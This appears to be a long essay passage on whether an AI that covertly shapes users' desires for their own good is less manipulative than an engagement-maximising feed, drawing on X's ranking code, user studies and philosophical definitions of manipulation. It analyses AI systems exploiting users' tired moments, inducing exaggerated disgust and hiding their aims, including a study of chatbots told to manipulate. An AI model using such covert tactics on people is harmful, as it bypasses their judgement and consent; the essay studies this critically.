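# Is an AI that shapes people's desires for their own good less manipulative than one that maximises engagement?

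## The same techniques with two different aims

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable, though philosophers disagree about its exact definition. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos and notifications each person sees, are often accused of it. Many of these are engagement systems, which choose content and prompts to maximise clicks, time spent or return visits. Their tools include notifications, streaks (counts of consecutive days of use), framing tailored to the individual user, and timing learned from the user's past behaviour.

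An AI could use all of these tools on the same people to weaken their cravings. It would message each user at the minute they tend to give in, in wording that has worked on them before, and over some months they would check their phone less and want less from it. Is this system less manipulative than the engagement system, or equally manipulative but in a better cause? The system is hypothetical, but much of the engineering already exists in ordinary social media feeds.

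### How an engagement system ranks

X, which was Twitter until 2023, released the core ranking code of its main feed in August 2026, including the weight on each signal, according to a TechCrunch story that Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, sets out the steps. When someone opens the app, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. For each post a model predicts how likely this particular person is to take each of about sixty actions, such as liking it, replying, copying the link, muting the author or reporting the post. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

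score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a predicted probability (or, for viewing time, a predicted number of seconds), and each w is the weight on it. The system then adjusts the scores. For example, posts from strangers lose a quarter of their score, and a second post by the same author loses more than a third. The system keeps the fifty highest-scoring posts and shows thirty-five of them. X gives the same outline in its documentation, describing the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

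In the August code a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. JOPR explains that these weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received, so the many readers who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken. If the model gives a post a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report, the like adds 0.05, the reply adds 0.10 and the report subtracts about 0.023, for a score of roughly 0.127. The weights are constants in a configuration file, and X changes them often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads every release, tracked the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December, when a like had a weight of 0.708.

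The last step is learning. Whether the user replies, scrolls past or closes the app, the system uses that response in its next round of predictions. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that this loop can alter what people want as well as record it. Behaviour often produces preferences, so a system that gets people to click on something may end up making them like it. Changing what a person wants, rather than helping them get what they already want, is called preference shaping. The paper calls for research and reports no new experiment, and it remains uncertain how far feeds change people's lasting desires.

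A feed of three posts is enough to see what the weights do. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Post | Reply | Reopens the app within the hour | Reports a weaker urge to check that evening | Engagement score | Craving-reducing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel over a football transfer | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1.70 | −1.10 |
| Friend's holiday photos | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.10 | −0.55 |
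| Two-minute breathing exercise | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.20 |

The engagement system gives a weight of 5 to a reply, 2 to reopening the app and 0 to a weaker urge. The quarrel therefore scores 5 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.60 = 1.70 and goes to the top. With weights of 0, −2 and 5 instead, the breathing exercise scores −2 × 0.15 + 5 × 0.30 = 1.20, and the order of the feed reverses.

The model, the record of the user's habits and the search for whatever influences that user all stay the same when the aim changes. If more users take up the exercise under the heading "Your friends are calmer than you", the system will learn to use that heading. It can score notifications in the same way, treating each combination of message and minute of the day as a candidate. A real feed would also need data on cravings. Answers to a nightly survey question might serve, though they would only be a proxy for what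 the designers care about.

### What users say they want

A natural defence of engagement ranking is that it gives people what they want, since nobody forces them to click. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. If the two matched, ranking by engagement would look more like serving people than manipulating them.

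In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether what engages people on Twitter matches what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Because the chronological set already reflects whom people chose to follow, any difference between the two sets comes from the ranking.

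Overall, participants rated the tweets from the engagement ranking slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking than with the chronological one. So people stayed longer with a feed whose political content they said they did not want. This is decent evidence that what engages people can differ from what they prefer on reflection, but only for some content. The small positive result overall is evidence against the idea that engagement ranking works against its users across the board.

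The researchers also re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated, this time by stated preference. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. About half of that small pool had come from the engagement ranking, so a full-scale version might behave differently. Still, ranking with a more respectable aim had an unintended side effect, and a craving-reducing system could have such effects too.

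A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests a reason for the gap. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring. People's own values correlated positively (0.30) with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and negatively (−0.15) with the values the ranking amplified. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies matched them much less, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to argue. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a system that learns from replies may keep showing people posts they object to. Epstein and colleagues say this mechanism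 still needs a causal test. Their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

Ranking posts by passive attention raises a similar worry. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute commentary on Twitter's 2023 code, warned that ranking by signals such as pausing over a post amplifies content that people "can't help rubbernecking". X's August 2026 code gave each predicted second of viewing a small positive weight of 0.004.

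### Craving, persuasion, coercion and nudges

The urge to look at a post one cannot ignore is close to what Buddhist ethics means by craving. The Pali word, *taṇhā*, means thirst. In the discourse that tradition regards as the Buddha's first, craving is the origin of suffering, and it includes the desire for sense pleasures, the desire to go on existing or to become something, and the desire to be rid of existence. A craving person clings to things that cannot last, and getting them brings only short relief before the thirst returns. Non-attachment is freedom from this clinging. It does not require a person to stop wanting things altogether, since Buddhist writers also recognise a wholesome desire to act, which includes the desire to practise. A non-attached person can enjoy a friend's photographs and put the phone down without feeling compelled to keep looking. Traditionally, people work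 toward this state themselves through ethical conduct, meditation and insight. A system that used well-timed prompts to produce it in them would be a different route, if it worked at all.

The worry about planted wants also has a secular form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who in 1958 called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" and compared its target to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Others have replied that advertising seldom manipulates anyone, or that its critics greatly overrate its power. Galbraith's phrase would also fit the craving-reducing system, since it too acts on consumer desire, though it reduces it.

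Whether the phrase is fair depends on how manipulation relates to other kinds of influence. Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons that the speaker thinks are good and letting the hearer assess them. An app does this if it shows a user how many hours they spent on the feed last week and argues that the time was badly spent. Coercion means getting someone to comply by force or by a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative, as when an employer tells workers to give up social media or lose their jobs. Much ordinary influence falls between the two. The Stanford entry gives the example of Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya and will not use force. He can still charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, play on her fears or lead her to doubt her own judgement, and most people would call at least some of this manipulation.

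A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing options or changing their costs much. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term as part of their case for libertarian paternalism, the idea of steering people toward what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging, and so is a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. Philosophers disagree about which of the psychological mechanisms behind nudges make them manipulative.

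Some post has to come first in a feed, but that does not justify choosing an order because it exploits a weakness in users, whether the top post is a quarrel or a breathing exercise. Defenders of nudges often point out that some presentation is unavoidable. The Stanford entry responds with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He uses this as cover to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse the shove.

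### Four cases and two questions

The engagement system and the craving-reducing system use the same techniques for different aims. Cases in which the techniques also differ would help show how much the aim and the techniques each matter.

| | Covert techniques | Disclosed and invited techniques |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim: engagement** | Engagement system | Disclosed engagement system |
| **Aim: reduced craving** | Craving-reducing system | Open system |

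At twenty to eleven at night, a user is tired and, as the model has learned, unlikely to resist a message. The engagement system sends "Three friends just posted". The craving-reducing system picks the same minute for the same reason, but sends "Three friends have finished their evening meditation". The disclosed engagement system also aims to bring the user back, but it has told the user that it sends messages at weak moments for this purpose, and the user has switched the feature on, perhaps for fun. The open system has the same aim as the craving-reducing system but acts with the user's consent. The user asked for help with late-night scrolling, knows why the message comes at that hour and can turn it off.

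Real systems do not always fit into one cell. When X published its ranking code, it said it wanted people to be able to answer for themselves "why they see particular content", Social Media Today reported. This is a limited form of disclosure, and the system still aims for engagement. But publishing the code does not mean that users have invited X to use it on them, and few users will ever read it. Commenters on Slashdot said that outsiders cannot check whether the published code is the code that runs.

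The engagement system and the craving-reducing system use the same techniques for different aims, while the open system has the same aim as the craving-reducing system but uses different techniques. The open system matters most for the argument, because someone who approves of the craving-reducing system may only be approving of its goal, which the open system shares. Any defence of the covert techniques therefore has to give some further reason for using them, for instance that the open system would work less well. Franklin and colleagues make the related point that people have preferences about which preferences to have, which philosophers call meta-preferences, and also about how their preferences come about. Someone may want to be free of craving and still object to getting there through a stream of calculated prompts.

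"Less manipulative" can mean that a system manipulates people less or that its manipulation is less wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates an identification question, about which influences count as manipulation, from an evaluation question, about when and why manipulation is wrong. Two people who both prefer the craving-reducing system might therefore disagree about whether it manipulates its users. One might say that it manipulates them as much as the engagement system does but wrongs them less because they benefit. The other might say that its good aim means it isn't manipulating them at all, much as a surgeon's incision is not an assault.

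How we define manipulation also limits what we can say about whether it is always wrong, and vice versa. If manipulation is every influence besides rational persuasion and coercion, and is always wrong, then it is wrong to charm a friend into coming to a party or to put fruit at eye level. The Stanford entry describes this conclusion as radical and one that few people are likely to accept. Anyone who rejects it but keeps the broad definition has to allow that some manipulation is permissible, and the craving-reducing system would be an obvious candidate.

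## Influence that bypasses or misleads reason

Most philosophers want a definition of manipulation narrower than every influence besides rational persuasion and coercion. Many define it as influence that bypasses or impairs a person's judgement. They disagree about what counts as bypassing or impairing judgement, so their definitions would count different messages from the craving-reducing system as manipulative.

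Suppose a user who tends to binge on short videos reaches for the app again at 10:40 at night. The system could send one of two messages. The first, the disgust prompt, is a picture of a thumb stirring a bowl of maggots, with the caption "This is what you're scrolling through". Its designers know that it makes the videos look more repulsive than they are. The second, the recall prompt, reads "Last Tuesday you watched until 1:40. On Wednesday you rated your mood 2 out of 10 and wrote 'wish I'd gone to bed'." All of this is true and comes from the user's own entries after the last binge. Both prompts are meant to make the user want the videos less, and either might get them to bed.

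### Getting past judgement altogether

Taken literally, bypassing reason means producing behaviour without any input from deliberation. The usual examples are subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning. If a message shown too briefly to notice could make people buy a Coke, almost everyone would call it manipulation, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy such techniques are far weaker than their reputation. Philosophers also invent purer cases, such as Alfred Mele's story of Beth, which Gorin (2014) recounts in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* Beth is an academic whose dean wants her to work harder. The dean hires psychologists to brainwash her, and they replace the values that held her back with those of a tireless scholar, without engaging her reasoning.

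A craving-reducing system has no such access to anyone's mind, and the closest it could come is conditioning. For example, the phone could give a faintly unpleasant buzz every time the user opened the video app, until after some weeks the icon itself put them off. Messages on a screen are different because the user can see the maggots, knows what the picture is about and can decide to watch the videos anyway. The same is true of the recall prompt. On the literal definition, neither the picture nor the prompt is manipulative, and nor is the engagement system's message "Three friends just posted".

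That requirement is too strict. None of the tactics Irving might try on Tonya would count either, since she goes on deliberating while he flatters her or makes her feel guilty. In Gorin's example, a candidate for president needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he quotes Scripture at rallies although he doubts that God exists. The voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him. His plan would fail if they could not draw that inference, so he manipulates them through their reasoning. One looser test is whether the influence escapes conscious attention, which makes covertness the criterion. Another is what the influence adds to a person's deliberation.

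### Influence that gives no reasons

The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulating a person "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" without interfering with their options. His account includes preferences, so it suits a system that shapes what people want. The Stanford entry considers one reading of Raz, on which an influence perverts a decision by introducing something non-rational, meaning something that is no reason for or against the choice. The disgust prompt does this, because maggots have no bearing on whether to watch a video.

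But so do many harmless things. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, mentions smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview. A suit is almost no evidence of how someone will work, and candidates wear one because it impresses people anyway. Graphic warnings about smoking are a closer parallel to the disgust prompt. A smoker may learn nothing new from a photograph of a diseased lung, and the photograph works by frightening or revolting them, but it isn't obviously manipulative. Even the recall prompt is partly non-rational, since remembering a miserable Wednesday revives some of the misery.

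An obvious fix is to treat some emotions as rational, such as fear of lung cancer or regret over a lost night's sleep. But we would then have to explain which appeals to emotion are manipulative, and the Stanford entry points out that this is close to the original question.

### Failing to track reasons

Gorin rejects the common view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. In his most telling example, a politician called Candidate Green cares only about global warming but knows that she would lose if she said so. She finds out which policies are popular, argues persuasively for those, wins, and then pursues climate measures that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies might also have been the right ones, in which case her voters had good reasons for what they did and acted on them. He still thinks she manipulated them, because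 she chose her arguments only for their effect.

His positive view is that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. In the full definition, which Cohen quotes, A manipulates B if A deliberately and without coercion influences B to do something, and one of these conditions holds:

1. A believes that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B has sufficient reason, but that reason is not what motivates A.
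3. B's sufficient reason does motivate A, but A leads B to act for some other reason.
4. A uses means of influence that do not reliably track reasons.

Suppose the designers want the user to stop because sleep matters more to this person than another hour of videos. The disgust prompt then meets condition 3, because it gets the user to stop for a different reason, namely that the videos are revolting. (If revulsion is not a reason at all, the prompt meets condition 4.) The recall prompt gives the user the designers' own reason, which is that late nights leave this person miserable. It may still meet condition 4, depending on how the system picks its messages. A system that learns only from results will send whichever message works best, whether or not it is true. Whether tonight's message is true is then a matter of luck, as the quality of Green's arguments was. The designers could prevent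 this by allowing only statements that match the user's log.

Condition 4 is the weak point of the definition. Cohen objects that a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder doesn't reliably track reasons either, yet isn't manipulation. He also argues that some manipulation meets none of the other three conditions. In his example, Michael advises Rachel to take a master's degree, solely because it is excellent advice. He plans to enrol too, but Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he makes the suggestion in a flat voice to hide his enthusiasm. Cohen calls this manipulative. Gorin could reply that the flat voice meets condition 4 because it doesn't track reasons, but that condition would also count the pat on the shoulder as manipulation.

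Another of Cohen's examples matters more for an app. David wants Dina to come to a party because her friend may come too. He gives Dina a good reason to go, which is that she will make useful contacts. His private hope would seem irrelevant if Dina had asked for his advice, but the same words would look manipulative if he had sought her out knowing that she was attracted to him. Gorin's conditions leave out who started the conversation. It likewise seems to matter whether the user asked for the recall prompt, as a user of the open system would have.

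It is also unclear which reasons an influence has to track. A designer with Buddhist convictions may think the user has reason to give up craving entertainment altogether, while the user sees reason only to be asleep by midnight on weekdays. A prompt could track the designer's reasons but not the user's. The Stanford entry concludes that this approach is hard to evaluate until its defenders settle which reasons count.

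### Faulty feelings and mistakes

In 1996 Robert Noggle, who also wrote the Stanford entry, defined manipulation as trying to make someone's mental states fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, a desire should agree with what the person believes there is reason to do, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Deception is the kind of manipulation that targets belief. Noggle's definition closely fits the disgust prompt.

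Feeling sick at a harmless video is an unfitting emotion, so designers who set out to produce it are manipulating the user. Regret about a miserable Wednesday is fitting, the belief that it happened is true, and the memory is relevant to tonight's choice. Noggle's definition therefore counts only the nausea prompt as manipulative, although both prompts share an aim and might have the same effect on bedtime. The definition can also explain why an honest smoking warning is acceptable, since fear in proportion to a danger helps people decide. Noggle's test, as Cohen quotes him, is whether the influencer is trying to "improve or degrade" the other person's decision-making situation.

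Noggle's definition of manipulation depends on the influencer's own ideals. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, explains this by comparing manipulation to deception, which depends on what the deceiver believes to be true. Buddhist texts include meditations on the repulsiveness of food and of the body, and a designer influenced by them might sincerely think that maggots give a fair picture of what people consume at midnight. That designer would be honestly trying to correct the user's feelings, and so would not be manipulating anyone on Noggle's definition, however unfair the user found the picture. Some philosophers prefer an objective standard, on which sincerity is no defence, but they then need to explain what makes a video more or less disgusting in fact.

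Gorin and Klenk both object that Noggle's definition misses manipulation for the target's own good. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad in front wants pupils to eat well and doesn't intend to give them faulty beliefs or feelings. This objection has less force in the case of the disgust prompt. Its designers may want good behaviour, but they intend to produce it by exaggerating a feeling, and Noggle's ideals apply to that feeling.

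Cohen's shrewd beggar is a harder case. He follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, and only then asks the father for money. With his children watching and his hand already in his pocket, the father gives. The father acts on values he really holds, and none of his beliefs or feelings is faulty, yet Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him. If so, an accurate recall prompt could be manipulative through its timing alone. Not everyone will agree, since charity collectors also choose where to stand and people don't usually consider them manipulative.

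In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) now defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. He intends this definition to include pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their better judgement. The disgust prompt introduces a mistaken appraisal of the videos. The recall prompt introduces no mistake tonight, but it could over a few months. Suppose the user binges ten times and feels wretched after six of them. If the system sends a recall prompt only after those six, every prompt will be true, but together they will give the user the impression that a binge always ends badly. To avoid that, the system would also have to report the mornings when the user felt good, which would do less to weaken the craving.

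Philosophers still dispute this definition. The Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026) lists a new defence of it by Noggle and a paper by Cohen, who suspects that no definition can capture manipulation. He thinks people can't apply any of the proposed criteria correctly unless they already have some sense of what manipulation is.

### Enough room for reflection

Sunstein (2015), one of the inventors of the nudge, uses a looser test in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*. He counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He explains that without the word "sufficiently", the definition might cover a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice, or a public campaign that uses graphic images to stop people texting while driving. Manipulation comes in degrees, with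 subliminal advertising a clear case and a deer warning sign clearly outside the definition. For example, Sunstein considers it mildly manipulative for officials to say that a habit triples people's risk of dying from heart disease when the risk goes from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, because the ratio alarms people much more than the two figures would.

Sunstein has since put more emphasis on trickery and respect. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he calls manipulation a form of trickery that fails to respect people as capable of reflective choice. As an example of manipulation, he told the interviewer that he had two children and two dogs and didn't know how he would cope if people disliked his book. That book, *Manipulation*, lists among its test cases a platform whose AI maximises engagement and a government that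 requires frightening pictures on cigarette packets.

The recall prompt does better on this test than the disgust prompt because it gives the user something to think about. The user might answer that tomorrow is Saturday and a late night won't matter, but has no comparable answer to a bowl of maggots. However, Sunstein's test also depends on how well the person can deliberate at the time, and the system chose twenty to eleven because the user is tired then. The same prompt at lunchtime would leave more room for reflection but would probably have less effect.

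Sunstein notes in a footnote that some judgements are properly automatic, such as an immediate attraction to certain foods. Changing such an attraction with vivid pictures doesn't cut short any deliberation that should have taken place, but he leaves open whether it is still manipulation. A designer could defend the disgust prompt on the same grounds, since the user never reasoned their way into wanting the videos. But the user could have reflected on whether to get rid of the craving, and the picture doesn't help them do that.

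Cohen notes that how much reflection is sufficient depends on prevailing norms. People know roughly what to expect from a car advertisement or a job candidate, but they have had little time to form expectations about software that tries to change what they want. Sunstein's test therefore gives less guidance about such software than about billboards.

### If craving is itself a distortion

A defender of the disgust prompt can accept much of this and still object to the starting point. The user was not reasoning calmly until the maggots appeared. Craving had already made the videos look better than they are, and the picture pushes the user's judgement back to where it would have been without the craving. The argument has four premises:

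1. Craving makes its object seem better than it is.
2. This user is in the grip of such a craving when the prompt arrives.
3. The prompt cancels the distortion without overshooting.
4. An influence that brings someone's appraisal closer to the truth is not manipulation, whatever means it uses.

If all four are true, the disgust prompt is not manipulation.

The claim that craving misrepresents its object assumes that desires can be accurate or inaccurate. The philosopher Hazlett, as summarised by Philosophy News, holds that a desire is accurate only if its object is good. Others deny that desires can be accurate at all, since wanting something is not describing it. Even on Hazlett's view, the claim about craving needs more support, because a funny video is good in a small way, and the desire for it may be accurate but too strong. The Buddhist diagnosis identifies a more specific error, clinging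 to what cannot last, but someone who wants ten minutes of amusement and gets it has not made that error.

The system infers from past behaviour that this user is craving something tonight, and it will sometimes be wrong. People also open a video app to answer a friend or because the bus is late. When the inference is wrong, the system has no distortion to correct.

The correction can also be too large. Suppose half an hour of videos is worth 4 out of 10 to the user on calm reflection, but craving makes it look like 9. A picture that takes off 5 points would correct the error. But the system's score rises as the urge weakens, so it will favour a picture that takes off 8 and leaves the user at 1. On an evening without craving, even the milder picture would take the user from 4 to −1. Nothing in the training indicates that the correct value is 4. The designers could ask users on calm days what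 the videos are worth to them and train the system towards that figure, but it would then no longer be trained to make craving as weak as possible.

Noggle comes close to accepting the last premise, that an influence which makes someone's appraisal more accurate is not manipulation. Cohen reports him as holding that a psychologist who conditions a patient to have desires that fit the patient's own beliefs about what there is reason to do is practising therapy, not manipulation. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* also states Noggle's definition as a comparison, in which the manipulator makes a person's attitudes conform less closely to the manipulator's ideals than they otherwise would. If the user would otherwise have a strong craving, inducing the right amount of disgust might therefore not count as manipulation. But the therapy example relies on the patient's own beliefs, so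 it would not help with a user who sees nothing wrong with the videos.

Cohen replies that a process can be manipulative even when its outcome is ideal. He cites Freud's account of transference, in which a patient transfers love for a parent to the analyst, who uses it to bring out what the patient is hiding. Cohen thinks this is clearly manipulative even if the patient benefits. In the disgust prompt, even a perfect correction would leave the user with an inflated attraction and an inflated revulsion that happened to balance. The user would do the sensible thing for a bad reason, which can also count as manipulation on the philosopher Massimo Renzo's account.

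Gorin describes a case much like the one the defender has in mind. A severely depressed patient cannot easily make the decision that her own considered judgement supports, so her doctor gets her to make it by choosing how to frame the information. The framing replaces the reasoning that depression has impaired. Gorin thinks the doctor does nothing wrong, because the patient is not responsive enough to reasons and has good reason, from her own point of view, to make the decision. But he still calls it manipulation. On his view, then, even if a craving overwhelmed the user's judgement, the disgust prompt would still be manipulative and at most excused. An evening urge to watch videos is seldom that strong. Most users could still understand the recall prompt, which corrects an inflated idea of the videos by telling the truth.

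## Hidden influence, and what happens when people discover it

The recall prompt is accurate, but it omits that the system picked 10:40 because the user is tired then. On one influential account, this kind of concealment distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

### What has to be hidden

The political theorist Alan Ware gave an early version of the account in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought manipulation was covert in that the target doesn't know or doesn't understand how someone is influencing her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum extended the idea to software in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). They define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware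 of it and "couldn't easily become aware" of it by trying to understand what was affecting them.

The condition about trying excludes influences that a person has merely overlooked. Shoppers seldom notice background music, but they could easily work out that it is there and why. A user who wondered about the 10:40 prompt would find nothing about tired evenings in its wording or the settings menu, because the reason for it lies in the system's predictions.

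Like Noggle, Susser and colleagues count deception as one kind of manipulation, but manipulators can also tell only the truth, for instance by framing it in a certain way or mentioning what other people have chosen. When the targets find out, they feel played because they realise that they did not understand their own motives at the time.

This definition doesn't depend on who benefits. "Three friends just posted" and "Three friends have finished their evening meditation" arrive at the same minute for the same undisclosed reason, so they are equally covert. Susser and colleagues likewise consider it plausibly manipulative to nudge people by putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, because this works outside their awareness and uses a bias. They add that some greater benefit might justify it.

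A little evidence suggests that observers also recognise manipulation when its aim is good. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask a chatbot for everyday advice. In four of the six conditions, the chatbot had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The aim was harmful in two of these conditions (for example, making the user dependent on AI) and prosocial in the other two. Two trained annotators rated 17 of the conversations for manipulation, and their ratings separated all four conditions from the two controls almost perfectly. However, the sample was small, the annotators often gave different scores, and they may have been reacting to the tactics more than to the concealment.

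Other philosophers think only the intention has to be hidden. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield holds that they must use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. By this standard, the craving-reducing system could be the more manipulative of the two, despite its good intentions. Most people know that a social media company wants them back on its app, so "Three friends just posted" conceals little about its purpose. Few people expect an app to try to make them want it less, so a user who received the meditation message would probably assume the same commercial motive and be wrong.

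Under Whitfield's definition, a manipulator must also be trying to get the target to want or do something other than what the manipulator takes the target's will to be. If a user has often said that they wish they cared less about their phone, designers who act on that wish may not meet this condition, so they may not count as manipulators. But at 10:40 the same user wants to watch videos, and the definition doesn't settle which desire counts as the user's will. Either way, the condition concerns what the user wants, not whether the designers' aim is good.

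### Nagging and guilt trips

Some manipulation is obvious to everyone involved. In the Stanford entry's example, a teenager nags a parent for a new phone, and the parent knows what the teenager is doing, how it works and why. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, discusses the philosopher Anne Barnhill's example of a guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice could describe his tactic. A craving-reducing system could be just as open, with a message such as "Your daughter has noticed how much you scroll. We want you to feel bad about that."

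Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the tactic and failed. They also argue that once people know about an influence, they can weigh it like any other factor in the decision. This is partly true of Janice, who can remind herself that her father always exaggerates. It doesn't fit the teenager, who never hid anything and may succeed by wearing the parent down. Whitfield's appeal to deniability doesn't help much either, since the teenager has no need to deny wanting the phone.

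Klenk also argues that whether a salesperson manipulates a customer should depend on what the salesperson does, not on whether the customer happens to be alert. Suppose a car salesperson plays on a customer's pride by asking what colleagues would think of the car, and the customer sees through it. If manipulation has to be hidden, the salesperson hasn't manipulated the customer. Klenk also worries that the hidden-influence account makes victims partly responsible for failing to notice, and that it encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

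A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, although it deceives no one. "Manipulate" could work like "deceive" and apply only when the attempt succeeds, and we could still blame people for trying. Susser and colleagues say that attempted covertness is central to manipulation, even though they reserve the word for attempts that succeed. This distinction accounts for the alert customer, but not for Janice or the nagged parent. So hiding an influence is a common way to manipulate people, but probably not the only way. A system could disclose everything it does and still manipulate its users through guilt.

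### Announcing a technique and announcing each use

A system can disclose that it uses a technique and still hide each use of it. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) imagines a government that tries to reduce obesity by inserting pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, each too brief for viewers to notice. Thaler and Sunstein object that viewers cannot see what is happening. The government could respond by announcing that it uses subliminal images, which Bovens calls type interference transparency because it discloses the type of technique. Thaler and Sunstein would still object, since no viewer could tell when an image was on the screen. Bovens concludes that they also want token interference transparency, which means that people can recognise each use.

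A cafeteria can meet this standard because anyone can look at the counter and see that the fruit comes first. It could also put up a sign explaining the arrangement, and Bovens drafts one. But he thinks these techniques "work best in the dark", so he settles for a weaker requirement, that a watchful person could in principle detect each use. This protects people who never agreed to be nudged. It also lets citizens check what their government is doing, since a government allowed to use subliminal images could later use them to promote its own re-election.

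When X published its ranking code, it disclosed at most a type of technique. Individual uses are much harder to detect on a phone than in a cafeteria, because everyone in the queue sees the same counter, whereas phone users see only their own notifications and have nothing to compare them with. A very watchful user who kept a diary for several weeks might notice that the messages arrive on bad evenings, but few people would do this, and the system would keep changing its timing in the meantime. In this respect personalised prompts are closer to the case of the carrot-eaters than to that of the fruit. The open system avoids the problem because the user knows why each message comes when it does.

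Thaler and Sunstein also rely on the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, under which a government should not adopt any policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. A good aim makes a difference here, because the designers of the craving-reducing system might be happy to explain it publicly, while an engagement company would find it awkward to admit that it waits until people are tired. But a policy can pass this test even if nobody affected by it has heard of it, and the designers' willingness to explain themselves is little use to users who don't know there is anything to ask about. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, argue that nudging isn't necessarily acceptable even when it satisfies the principle.

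De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a hidden influence need not be hard to resist. For example, a user can ignore the 10:40 prompt and carry on watching without knowing anything about its timing. Disclosure may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as letting people decide whether they want the system at all.

### Reactance, and whether disclosed nudges still work

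If nudges work best when people don't notice them, designers with good aims have a reason to keep quiet, since disclosure would deprive some users of the benefit. Reactance is one reason to expect hidden nudges to work better. According to the theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966, people who believe they are free to do something feel an urge to restore that freedom when someone appears to threaten it. The urge is stronger when the freedom matters more to them or the threat is larger. They may do the very thing they feel pushed away from, come to like it more, or turn against whoever is pushing.

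Users who learn what the craving-reducing system is doing may find the videos more attractive than before. Reactance would begin only when they found out, because they see no threat while the influence is hidden. An honest notice at the start could also provoke reactance, though perhaps more mildly.

Researchers have tested whether such notices weaken nudges, mostly with defaults, the options that take effect unless a person chooses something else. In one of the first experiments, in 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about the medical treatment they would want at the end of their lives, with one option already selected. Some people learned about the default before choosing, and others learned about it afterwards and could then change their answers. The default still influenced choices in both groups. In a 2018 experiment with real money, Hendrik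 Bruns and colleagues set a default of giving away €8 of a €10 fee. Telling participants about the default's influence, its purpose or both did not significantly change how much they gave, and participants who had this information did not feel more pressured.

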